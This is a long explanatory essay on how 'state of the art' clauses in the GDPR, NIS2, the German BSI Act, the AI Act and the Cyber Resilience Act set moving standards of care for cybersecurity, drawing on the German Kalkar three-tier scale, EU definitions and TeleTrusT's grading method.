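# "State of the art" clauses as moving standards of care in cybersecurity law

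## What a "state of the art" clause is and where EU security law uses one

A state of the art clause is a legal provision that ties the security an organisation must provide to the current level of technology rather than to a fixed list of measures. The best known of several in European Union law is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. Others are in NIS2, a 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as energy, transport and cloud computing; the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers hardware and software products; and the AI Act, also from 2024. None of these laws defines "state of the art".

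A "state of the art" clause helps set a standard of care, the level of protection the law expects of someone in a given position. The organisation has to work out for itself which measures meet that level, and a regulator or court may later disagree. Because attacks and defences change, the same clause can require more in 2026 than it did in 2018 without being amended.

### Fixed rules and open standards

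A law can require companies to encrypt customer data with a particular algorithm and a minimum key length. Lawyers call this a rule. A law can instead require a result, such as security "appropriate to the risk", and leave the method open. Lawyers call this a standard, but engineers use the same word for technical documents such as the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security.

A rule that names a specific technology is quick to comply with and easy to check, but it goes out of date. The United States adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with a 56-bit key, in 1977. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found such a key in under three days. A statute that required this cipher would have kept requiring it until the legislature amended the law, and a company that had switched to a stronger cipher would have been in breach.

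Amending a law takes months even when legislatures move quickly. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Commission proposed the latest amendment to the EU's AI Act, a set of "targeted" simplifications, on 19 November 2025, and the final text reached the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Eight months is quick for EU legislation, but if a statute required a specific cipher and that cipher were broken, it would be a long time to leave the requirement in place.

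An open standard avoids this problem, but somebody still has to decide what its words require. The German essay *Prozedurales IT-Sicherheitsrecht* ("procedural IT security law") describes the core of the field as a duty to contain the risks that arise from one's own information technology, limited by the open concept of appropriateness. It then raises the question of whether this rough outline is enough or the law should also prescribe a procedure for managing risk. The question is fair, because a small company learns very little from the word "appropriate" about what to buy.

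The AI Act sets "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Once the Commission accepts a standard as a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider that follows it complies with the Act (a "presumption of conformity"). The Commission asked for the AI standards by 30 April 2025, and in July 2026 the legislature postponed the duties themselves, partly because the standards were late.

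Most laws mix the two techniques. NIS2 has an open standard in Article 21(1), followed by a list of ten subjects that every organisation's measures must at least cover, including incident handling, backups, supply chain security and staff training. The list names topics and almost never specific security techniques. It comes closest to a technical rule with multi-factor authentication, but requires it only "where appropriate". The GDPR treats encryption the same way. Neither provision specifies an algorithm or a key length.

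For its federal administration, Germany combines published requirements with a state of the art clause. Under section 44 of the BSI Act (BSIG), the law governing the country's cybersecurity agency, federal bodies must follow the agency's published minimum requirements, and a body that does so normally satisfies the general security duty too. The agency must regularly evaluate those requirements and develop them in line with the state of the art. Officials can therefore check their compliance against a list, which the agency can revise without going back to parliament.

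### The wording of three laws

Article 32 of the GDPR (*Security of processing*) requires the controller and the processor to implement "appropriate technical and organisational measures", taking into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing and the risk to people. A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The United Kingdom kept the article's opening sentence unchanged when it left the EU.

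Article 21(1) of NIS2 follows the same pattern with a few additions. The measures must be "appropriate and proportionate", and the organisation must consider relevant European and international standards where they apply. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* reproduces the article and the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. In the AI Act, the relevant wording is in Articles 8(1) and 15 of the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), which includes the July 2026 amendments.

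| | GDPR, Article 32(1) | NIS2, Article 21(1) | AI Act, Articles 8(1) and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Controllers and processors of personal data | "Essential" and "important" entities, through national law | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What the duty protects | Personal data, and the people behind the data | The entity's network and information systems, and those who rely on its services | The AI system, against outsiders who try to manipulate it |
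| Level of security | Appropriate to the risk | Appropriate to the risks posed | "Appropriate" |
| Role of the state of the art | A factor to take into account | A factor to take into account | A factor to take into account, in its "generally acknowledged" form |
| Cost | Named | Named | Absent from both articles |
| Technical standards | Absent; approved codes of conduct and certificates can help to show compliance | Named, where applicable | Absent; harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity under Article 40 |
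| Other factors | Nature, scope, context and purposes of processing; likelihood and severity of harm | Exposure to risk, size, likelihood and severity of incidents, effects on society and the economy | Intended purpose, the provider's risk management system, the circumstances and the risks |

A hospital defending its data security under the GDPR can argue that a measure was too expensive for the risk it addressed, but Articles 8(1) and 15 of the AI Act give the provider of a high-risk AI system no such express argument. Article 17(2) lets a smaller provider run a smaller quality management system, but the provider must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires. A provider might be able to raise cost through the word "appropriate" or the general EU principle of proportionality, but should not count on it.

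### What the verbs do

The GDPR and NIS2 require organisations to take the state of the art into account, but the level of security they must ensure is one that fits the risk. An organisation can therefore comply with a simpler measure if the best available one is out of proportion to a modest risk, though it must still have considered the state of the art. Recital 81 of NIS2 lists the state of the art, alongside cost, among the considerations that keep the burden on organisations proportionate, so the phrase can support an argument for less demanding measures as well as for stricter ones.

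German law uses a stronger verb. NIS2 is a directive, so each Member State has to turn it into national law. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, did this on 13 November 2025 with an act that rewrote the BSIG (Federal Law Gazette 2025 I No. 301, as cited by the law firm SZA, 2026). Section 30 contains the security duty. In the wording that appears in the compliance-software company Cyberday's *Konzepte in Bezug auf die Risikoanalyse*, the measures "sollen den Stand der Technik einhalten" (should comply with the state of the art). In the same sentence, the measures should only take European and international standards into account ("berücksichtigen"), but they must ("müssen") rest on an all-hazards approach. These differences in wording are presumably deliberate, since the verbs all appear in one sentence.

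The Bundestag passed this wording unchanged. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), the official print sent to Germany's upper house, lists the Bundestag's changes to the government's bill, and none of them affects section 30.

German lawyers usually read "soll" as a duty that applies unless there is a special reason to depart from it. Suppose a regional logistics company protects its administrators' remote logins with codes sent by text message, when phishing-resistant hardware keys have become established. Under the wording of NIS2, the question is whether the company's security as a whole fits its risks, taking into account hardware keys, their price and the company's size. Under section 30, the shortfall itself requires an explanation from the start, though the company may well have a good one.

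It is uncertain how often this changes the outcome. A German court has to read section 30 in the light of the directive, and proportionality still applies: the government's bill, as the Bundestag printed it, adopts the NIS2 list of minimum measures but varies their intensity by category of organisation. Section 65, the penalty provision, allows fines for anyone who fails to take the measures that section 30(1) requires, or takes them incorrectly, incompletely or late. The sentence on the state of the art describes those measures but is outside section 30(1), so an authority that wants to fine a company for outdated technology would have to argue that outdated measures were not the measures that section 30(1) requires. Failure to document compliance is a separate offence and probably easier to prove.

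The German formula is older than NIS2, as the previous version of the BSIG already applied nearly the same wording to operators of critical infrastructure. The big change is the number of organisations it now covers. RAK LAW's *NIS2 & Lieferkettensicherheit* (2026) counts more than 29,000 in 18 sectors, up from about 2,000 under the first NIS directive, and gives fines of up to €10 million.

In some provisions, "state of the art" describes the security measure itself, which leaves less room to weigh the measure against factors such as cost. For example, the first annex of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), as excerpted by the Danish standards body Dansk Standard, requires products to protect the confidentiality of data, for instance by encrypting it with "state of the art mechanisms". Encryption is only an example, because the words "such as" introduce it and the text allows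 other technical means. But a manufacturer that chooses encryption will find it hard to defend an outdated cipher on grounds of cost, since the mechanism itself must be "state of the art".

Article 4a of the AI Act, new since July 2026, is stricter still. It lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in their systems, but only if they apply "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures". A provider that does not meet this condition loses permission to use the data.

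### Where the AI Act puts the phrase

The AI Act applies a state of the art clause to cybersecurity through Article 8(1). That article requires high-risk AI systems to comply with a group of requirements in view of their intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". The group includes Article 15, which requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but does not itself contain the words "state of the art".

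The phrase therefore applies to Article 15 indirectly, through Article 8(1). "Generally acknowledged" may point to a lower level than "state of the art" alone, since German law has a three-tier scale on which generally accepted practice ranks below the state of the art. The reference to AI technologies also makes it unclear whether Article 8(1) covers ordinary security measures. Protection against poisoned training data is plainly an AI-related technology, but it is less clear whether server room locks or hardware keys are, and a provider could argue that Article 8(1) does not cover them. The argument looks weak, because Article 15 would still require an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but the text does not rule it out.

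Recital 74 explicitly ties cybersecurity to the state of the art: high-risk systems should meet an appropriate level of cybersecurity "in accordance with the generally acknowledged state of the art". This wording creates a stronger link than "taking into account". Recitals are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues expect them to be a likely starting point for any court that interprets these provisions, because the EU's Court of Justice has given recitals great weight in the past. Citing the phrase as part of Article 15 is still an error that an opponent will correct.

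Article 15 also covers a narrower range of threats than its title suggests. It requires AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter the systems' "use, outputs or performance", which describes manipulation. The article mentions theft of information later, when it lists "confidentiality attacks" among the AI-specific problems that technical solutions must address where appropriate. Accidental faults fall under robustness, a separate requirement.

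Article 15(1) also requires systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". This could mean that a provider has to keep security appropriate as attacks improve, long after the sale, or only that the system must not get worse than it was on the first day. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent" performance, so the text alone does not settle which reading is correct.

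### What applies in December 2026

The GDPR and NIS2 clauses apply now, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) postponed them.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| NIS2 security duties in Germany | December 2025 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment, education or credit | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
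| Cyber Resilience Act, main product requirements, as adopted in 2024 | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products, for example medical devices or toys | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

In recital 40 of the Omnibus, the European Union explained that it delayed the requirements because standards and guidance were late, national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Some systems get more time than the table suggests. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 come under the requirements only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

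Unlike a fixed rule, an open standard changes in content while it is postponed. A provider whose first high-risk system reaches the market in December 2027 will have to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art at that time, which will very likely be more advanced than anything the legislature had in mind when it adopted the Act in 2024. The exemption for older systems has the opposite effect, because a provider can keep selling new units of a model that was on the market before the cutoff date, without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same.

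The Cyber Resilience Act will also affect AI. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements is treated as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. For many products, what Article 15 requires may therefore depend in practice on the Cyber Resilience Act's annex, which refers to "state of the art mechanisms".

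The EU's Omnibus also refers to the state of the art. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, including general image generators that lack adequate safeguards. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A provider that matches the best in the field does not meet this test if its safeguards fail to reduce that likelihood sufficiently. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Article 32(1) of the GDPR and Article 21(1) of NIS2 refer to the state of the art without a comparable test of results, although both laws expect organisations to assess how effective their measures are.

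### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until an AI model performs well. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's knowledge or consent.

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights the way it can reset a stolen password or revoke the certificate for a stolen signing key. The theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it for some time. The thief can make more copies, run them on machines the developer cannot reach, and train away the safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous requests. A court order binds the people it names but does not delete files on unknown servers. Newer models will in time reduce the stolen model's commercial value, but years later it can still do whatever it could do when it was stolen.

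The AI Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, in Article 55 and a voluntary Code of Practice. Timing matters more for these models' weights than for most things security law protects, because a duty that becomes stricter after a theft can help protect the next model but not weights that have already been copied.

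## Deciding how advanced the required security must be

Some security techniques are in use at most companies, others are on sale but rare, and others exist only in research papers. To work out what a state of the art clause requires, an organisation must first decide how established a technique must be to count. The choice matters most for techniques that are new but already work. A strict reading requires an organisation to consider them now, while a lenient one lets it wait until most others have adopted them.

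The EU's security laws do not settle how advanced the required security must be, so lawyers borrow answers from other fields. The most developed answer comes from a German dispute over a nuclear reactor.

### The three-tier scale

On 18 December 1972 the German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". A regional court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to Germany's constitutional court.

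In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. The judges accepted its open wording because it lets authorities raise the required protection as knowledge advances, whereas rigid rules would hold back technical development and safety. They called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights".

The judges compared three formulas to explain what a legislature can choose from, and German lawyers now treat them as a scale. From least to most demanding, the formulas are the generally accepted rules of technology, the state of the art, and the state of science and technology. The case concerned only the most demanding formula, so the judges discussed the other two briefly, and later writers have filled in most of the detail.

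A technique belongs to the generally accepted rules of technology when most experts accept it and it has proved itself in practice. It does not have to be the best one available. A court only has to establish the majority view among people who work in the field, and published technical standards make this easier. *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’* (Schmitz) describes a presumption that such standards reflect the accepted rules. *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht* (Heselhaus, 2024), a legal opinion for the Swiss environment agency, points out that an opponent can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the standard is out of date. The drawback is that a better technique does not count until most of the profession accepts it.

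A technique can be state of the art without being generally recognized. *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (Marburger, 1981) describes the state of the art as the technical solutions that draw on the latest knowledge and control a hazard especially well. They need not be established, but experimental testing must give good assurance that they work in practice. Germany's law on industrial emissions has long had a similar definition, and Heselhaus infers from it that somebody must have used the technique successfully at least once. It remains open whether a pilot plant is enough, whether the user must belong to the same industry, and whether use abroad counts.

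To answer such questions, a court has to decide for itself which side of the experts' dispute has the better evidence, rather than adopt the majority view. This also limits what a company can prove with a certificate for a published security standard. The certificate is good evidence of accepted practice, but it shows little about techniques that appeared after the standard was written.

The state of science and technology includes the newest scientific findings, even if nobody has yet turned them into a working product. According to Marburger, a lone dissenter's results count in principle as much as the prevailing view, and so do results from other disciplines. But a hypothesis counts only if it has survived experimental tests. Otherwise the strictest formula would admit the least reliable knowledge and could leave people less safe than the milder formulas would.

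Under this formula, the authority must refuse a permit until the necessary precaution is feasible. The Atomic Energy Act made the permit conditional on whatever precaution scientific knowledge showed to be necessary, so the latest knowledge counts, in Schmitz's words, "regardless of whether it is technically feasible and available". Marburger derives the same principle from the state's constitutional duty to protect life, under which the state may not admit a new technology until its risks are sufficiently controllable.

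Even the Atomic Energy Act did not require absolute safety. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted a small remaining chance of an accident, provided it was as low as possible, and the worse the potential harm, the lower that chance had to be. Marburger argues that cost must also matter at the margin. Engineers can improve almost any safety standard with unlimited money, so a duty that ignored cost would never end. Marburger would let an operator stop once an accident is sufficiently improbable and a further precaution would cost far more than the added safety is worth, with safety taking priority in cases of doubt.

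Legislatures have good reasons for not always choosing the strictest formula. Heselhaus gives the example of structural engineering, where accepted practice is enough because buildings have always had to be safe and a better method of calculation is welcome but not urgent. When an activity puts human health at serious risk, every new gain in protection may be worth having at once. The state of the art is for cases in between, where the law aims for more than common practice but does not require every new scientific finding to be applied immediately.

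### Whether the scale works in EU law

Schmitz argues that EU law can use the scale too, because its categories are not tied to nuclear power or any other subject. They follow a technique as research produces it, a company brings it to market, its use spreads, and experts eventually stop recommending it. On this view, a security technique normally becomes state of the art when it is mature enough to go on sale. Schmitz adds that the test is objective, since it depends on whether the technique is generally available on the market. An organisation's own budget matters only afterwards, as a possible reason for using something less advanced.

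This has some support. Heselhaus compared technology clauses in EU, German, Austrian and Swiss law, mainly in environmental protection, and sorted the EU's clauses into the same three types. In a footnote to its Guidelines 4/2019, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, also mentions the Kalkar decision as a possible basis for an objective definition.

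But a German judgment does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which normally interprets the terms of EU law independently of national law. Schmitz's argument relies on the logic of the scale, not on an EU judgment adopting it.

A bigger difficulty is that EU legislation uses the phrase inconsistently. In the German text of the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, Heselhaus found references to the "state of the art", the "current" state of the art, the "latest" state of the art, the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and the state of science and technology. The wording seems to vary with how directly each provision affects patients' health, though not perfectly. Heselhaus concludes that the phrase's meaning depends on the provision, even within one law.

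The expression "generally acknowledged state of the art" fits the scale especially poorly, because general acknowledgement is the test for the accepted rules of technology and is not supposed to be necessary for the state of the art. The Medical Devices Regulation uses the expression in a requirement about patient safety, where a mild standard would be surprising. Heselhaus resolves this by pointing to the next words, which require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. Article 8(1) of the AI Act uses the same expression. There it probably requires more than common practice but less than the newest technique that works, a level for which the scale has no tier.

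German courts also have trouble with the scale. Heselhaus reports that they sometimes blend the accepted rules with the state of the art or confuse the two. This is partly because the accepted rules come from old criminal cases about building work, where judges had to read the law conservatively so that nobody would go to prison for missing a recent innovation. Judges who decide what a company should do next have less reason for such caution, so they stretch the same words to cover newer techniques. Lawyers also disagree about whether "generally accepted" requires only a majority of experts or a clearly predominant view.

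Being available on the market is also different from being shown to work, since companies sell security products that nobody has tested independently, and researchers publish well-tested free tools that no company sells. Under Marburger's description, the untested products are not yet state of the art, but the free tools may be. Under Schmitz's account, a measure normally becomes state of the art when it is launched on the market. Her paper measures availability by the market in general in one place and by "the operator in question" in another. The general test fits the GDPR better, because the GDPR treats the costs of implementation as a separate factor, and a test based on the individual operator would count them twice.

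The scale is still useful in EU law, mainly because it separates kinds of evidence. Lawyers need surveys and published standards to show accepted practice, and test results and examples of successful use to show the state of the art. This middle tier fits the GDPR and NIS2 best, because both laws use the term "state of the art" without the words "generally acknowledged" and let organisations weigh cost. The strictest tier, the state of science and technology, fits badly because it relies on a permit that an authority can refuse, and a hospital does not need a permit to keep patient records. If that tier applied to the hospital, and scientific findings showed the need for a protection that nobody could yet build, the hospital would have to switch off its systems, even though NIS2 exists to keep such services running.

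### Rival definitions

The EU institutions have explained similar phrases in several other documents. The explanations serve different purposes, and only some are about security.

The EDPB's Guidelines 4/2019 cover Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires data protection "by design and by default". Under the guidelines, controllers must take account of current progress in technology that is available on the market, and they must continuously reassess the state of the art. This definition of the state of the art falls in the middle tier of the German scale. A technique can meet it as soon as it goes on sale, even if it has few customers. The Board notes that Article 32 uses the same benchmark for security. Its guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that impose GDPR fines wrote them, so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

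The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) contains a milder definition. In it, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, and told them to understand the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" that is based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience and is "accepted as good practice in technology". The term "does not necessarily imply" the latest research if that research is still experimental or not mature enough.

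This is close to what German lawyers call the generally accepted rules of technology. A technique that works well but that few people use is unlikely to qualify, because it is not yet accepted good practice. However, the words "not necessarily" allow the standards bodies to include recent techniques, and there may be few others to choose from for some attacks on AI systems.

The definition has limited legal reach because the decision is addressed to CEN and Cenelec, not to companies or courts. It could still matter a great deal in practice, because harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, and a mild definition for those drafting them can lead to mild requirements for providers. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has its own definition.

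Product liability law, which requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, uses a much stricter formula. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the "state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went into circulation. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (Case C-300/95, 1997), the Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced knowledge, not the industry's usual practice. But the knowledge must have been accessible. The Advocate General in that case doubted that research published only in Chinese in a regional Manchurian journal would count.

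Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and keeps the defence, but the relevant period can extend beyond the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example by supplying updates.

This formula should not be applied to the GDPR or NIS2. It concerns what people could know about a defect, whereas a state of the art clause concerns which protections an organisation should use. The effect on a manufacturer also differs. For example, the maker of a connected insulin pump might use a well-regarded encryption chip that an academic paper has already shown how to break. The maker may be able to argue that the chip was state of the art because it was the best on the market. If an attacker then uses the flaw and a patient is injured, the maker can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered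 the defect.

EU environmental law shows that the legislature can write a fuller definition. The 2010 directive on industrial emissions requires "best available techniques" and defines each word, as Schmitz sets out. "Available" techniques are those developed on a scale that allows their use in the industry concerned "under economically and technically viable conditions", as long as the operator has reasonable access to them. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. This definition makes cost part of the standard, while the GDPR treats cost as a separate factor. The GDPR's structure is harder on a company with a small budget, which must admit that a better technique exists and then justify not using it.

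### Floor or ceiling

A definition of "state of the art" identifies which techniques qualify, but not whether an organisation must use them. The state of the art can be read as a floor, the least an organisation must do, or as a ceiling, the most that anyone can require of it.

Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella's opinion in case C-340/21 supports reading "state of the art" as a ceiling. The case followed a 2019 breach at Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, after which tax and social security data on millions of people appeared on the internet. According to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023), Pitruzzella treated the state of the art as a factor that limits the technological level of measures to what is "reasonably possible at the time of implementation". Advocates General propose solutions to the Court of Justice before it decides,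 but their opinions do not bind it. The Court gave its own judgment later in 2023.

The best argument for a ceiling is that no organisation can install a protection that does not exist. After a breach, an expert can nearly always think of a measure that would have stopped it, and without a ceiling a court might decide that the organisation should have had that measure. Marburger's argument about the Atomic Energy Act applies here too, that a duty without a limit never ends because engineers can always add another precaution. The GDPR and Recital 81 of NIS2 also suggest a ceiling, since both put the state of the art next to the costs of implementation, which plainly limit the duty.

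The Advocate General's limit depends on what is "reasonably possible", not on what is usual in an industry. A company can use a technique that is on sale and works, even if no competitor does. The limit therefore does not excuse a company that has merely matched the security of careless rivals.

The ceiling also applies to the measures, not to the activity itself. Article 32 of the GDPR requires a level of security appropriate to the risk, and sometimes even the best available technique will not reach it. Under Recital 84, a controller that cannot reduce a high risk with available technology at a reasonable cost should consult the data protection authority before it starts processing, and the authority can prohibit the processing. The result can resemble the refused permit under the Atomic Energy Act, except that here an authority has to intervene.

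The purpose of these clauses supports the floor reading. Heselhaus objects to calling them "flexible", because flexibility normally allows movement in any direction, while legislatures use technology clauses to strengthen protection. A clause that only excused organisations would do little for the people whose data or safety is at stake. A floor also treats competitors alike. In 2015 Germany's Federal Administrative Court dismissed worries about competitive disadvantage under an environmental clause because the same standard applied to every company in the industry. Heselhaus notes that this reasoning leaves out competitors abroad.

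Some texts clearly set a minimum level of security. Article 4a of the AI Act does this, as does the Cyber Resilience Act's annex for manufacturers that choose encryption. Section 30 of the German BSIG comes close because it uses a stronger verb.

The GDPR and NIS2 do not make the state of the art a strict floor. If every organisation had to match it in all circumstances, the references to cost and risk in the same sentence would be redundant, and a small sports club that keeps its members' phone numbers would need the same protection as a hospital. Reading it as a ceiling is closer to the text of these two laws, provided that the ceiling applies only to the choice of techniques. The minimum comes from the requirement in the same articles that security be "appropriate to the risk", and for a serious risk it may be as high as the ceiling.

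Article 8(1) of the AI Act does not create a strict minimum either, though cost is a weaker argument there than under the GDPR. A provider that wants to go below the generally acknowledged level would do better to argue that its system's intended purpose poses little risk.

The opinion in C-340/21 leaves some doubt about whose abilities matter. Schmitz treats the state of the art as purely objective, but SCL reports that the Advocate General also wants courts to weigh the "technological capacity of the controller" against the interests of the people affected. The two views are compatible if courts first establish what the market offers to anyone and then ask whether this controller had a good reason to use less. A technique would still count as state of the art even if the controller did not know about it.

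### One example under each definition

Take a hospital group in December 2026 that keeps the records of two million patients on rented cloud servers. Forty administrators can log in from home. The security team compares three arrangements:

- Passwords alone, with no second check.
- Phishing-resistant login, in which a small hardware key or a phone proves the administrator's identity with a cryptographic signature. The signature is tied to the genuine site's address, so a fake login page captures nothing that an attacker can reuse.
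- Hardware-protected computation, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory even while it is working on them, so that the cloud company's own staff should not be able to read the records.

Phishing-resistant login and hardware-protected computation defend against different attackers, and the hospital could use both. The table shows whether each arrangement would meet each definition. These are judgments about the definitions, and no court has ruled on them.

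| Definition | Passwords alone | Phishing-resistant login | Hardware-protected computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | No | Probably | No |
| State of the art on the German scale | No | Yes | Probably |
| State of science and technology | No | Yes, but perhaps not sufficient | Only if it withstands the latest research |
| EDPB guidelines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Commission's standardisation request | No | Yes | Probably not yet |

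Passwords alone do not meet any of the definitions of "state of the art". They were once accepted practice, but security experts long ago stopped recommending them as the only protection for administrators, so they have reached the end of the life cycle that Schmitz describes.

Phishing-resistant login meets nearly every standard. The only doubt is under the generally accepted rules, because there is disagreement over what general acceptance means. If it means acceptance by experts, the technique has a strong case, since government cybersecurity agencies recommend it. The case is weaker if general acceptance is measured by actual use, because many organisations still rely on codes sent by text message.

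Whether hardware-protected computation is state of the art depends on the definition. The large cloud companies sell it, which is enough under the market-based approach of the EDPB and Schmitz. It is also already in use, so it probably meets the German test of practical suitability. But most hospitals do not use it, and a standards body could reasonably conclude that it is not yet accepted good practice in the European Commission's sense.

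Under the "state of science and technology" standard, the answer would depend on published attacks. Researchers have broken several versions of hardware-protected computation, some with software alone and others with physical access to the machine. If the remaining weaknesses were serious and nobody could fix them, the hospital could not start at all under a law like the Atomic Energy Act.

Product liability law is not in the table because its formula does not rank protections. The law would matter to the processor's maker if a flaw in the product caused damage that the directive covers. A published attack would then make it very hard for the maker to prove that nobody could have discovered the flaw. The maker could not defend itself by showing that the rest of the industry had the same problem.

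A measure that meets a definition of "state of the art" is not automatically compulsory, because under the GDPR the hospital must also weigh cost and risk. Two hardware keys for each of the forty administrators, at about €50 a key, would cost about €4,000. The login protects two million health records, so the hospital will struggle to justify not buying them.

Whether the hospital must use hardware-protected computation is less clear. It might have to move its database to different servers and change its software, and the technique mainly protects against the cloud company's staff and anyone who takes over its systems. If the hospital considers the technique, finds that the change would cost a great deal and has other good protection against those attackers, it can probably decline under the GDPR. It could also decline under section 30 of the BSIG, but it would have to justify the departure.

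## Turning the phrase into a list of measures

The hospital group had to judge for itself whether each measure protecting its records was established enough to count as state of the art. Few organisations have the staff to do that for every measure they use, so they look for a document in which someone else has already assessed the measures.

A German industry association publishes a document that grades individual security techniques. The European Commission has turned part of NIS2 into detailed requirements, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has published guidance on how to meet them. European standards bodies are drafting a standard for the AI Act that could give a legal advantage to providers who follow it. These documents differ greatly in legal force, and the German one has none.

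### How TeleTrusT grades a measure

TeleTrusT, Germany's IT Security Association, set up a task force in 2015, when a new law required operators of critical infrastructure to comply with the state of the art without defining it. The task force published its first guideline in 2016. Since 2019, the guideline has been available in English and TeleTrusT has published it in cooperation with ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, according to *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a set of slides from UNINET, an Austrian consultancy that takes part in the task force.

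TeleTrusT (2023, English edition) defines the state of the art as the "best performance of an IT security measure available on the market" for achieving the law's security objective. The task force uses the three-tier scale from the Kalkar case and, like Schmitz, counts a measure as state of the art once it reaches the market. In the 2018 edition, a measure's life cycle ended with the generally accepted rules. The 2023 edition adds a later stage, when experts lose confidence in a measure or its manufacturer stops supporting it, and organisations should no longer use it.

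The grading works as follows:

1. Somebody proposes a measure, and the task force decides whether to take it up. The description follows a template that covers the threats the measure counters, how it works and which security objectives it serves.
2. IT security experts assess the proposal anonymously on an online platform. The template contains simple questions about two things: how far experts recognise the measure, and how far it has proved itself in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each tier of the scale, and each answer needs a reason.
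3. A points system converts the answers into an average for recognition and an average for proof in practice.
4. The two averages fix the measure's position on a diagram, with proof in practice along the bottom and recognition up the side.
5. A panel discusses the result and agrees on it. The panel also checks that the text is correct and up to date, and can send it back to its author with reasons.

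TeleTrusT (2018) marked the threshold as a green area of the diagram and treated a measure as state of the art if its point fell inside. The 2023 edition describes the edges of this area. The left edge is market entry, and anything before it is still research, however highly experts regard it. On the right, the state of the art gradually merges into the generally accepted rules, and TeleTrusT concedes that this boundary is hard to draw. Measures that experts hardly recognise are at the bottom of the diagram and do not qualify, even if many companies still use them.

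In a hypothetical example, an answer earns one point for the research tier, two for the state of the art and three for the accepted rules. Experts give a new tool for detecting stolen passwords 3, 2 and 2 on recognition, and 2, 1 and 2 on proof in practice. The averages are about 2.3 and 1.7, so the tool is well regarded and fairly new in use, roughly as a state-of-the-art measure should be. A tool averaging 3 on both would belong to the accepted rules. One averaging 3 for practice and 1 for recognition would be long established but no longer well regarded by experts.

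In slides from April 2025, UNINET classifies multi-factor authentication as state of the art, along with endpoint detection and response, which is software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack. It classifies post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, as not yet state of the art. UNINET marks this last result as a constructed example, so it is not a real assessment. It is still an awkward example, because post-quantum cryptography already met the guideline's own test of market entry. The US standards agency NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage were already using the technique.

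### Weak points in the method

The definition refers to the most effective measure, but the questions are about recognition and use. TeleTrusT assumes that each measure suits its purpose, without checking individual cases. A good grade therefore shows that a measure is established, but is only indirect evidence that it stops attackers. Experts usually have reasons for recognising a measure, but they can all be wrong about a popular product.

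The guideline is also inconsistent about testing. Under the chapter on method, a measure becomes state of the art no later than its market launch. But in the general notes on choosing products, TeleTrusT writes that a product "must have been tested successfully in practice". Schmitz and Marburger disagree on the same point, so a company that relies on a very new product would be wise to have its own test results.

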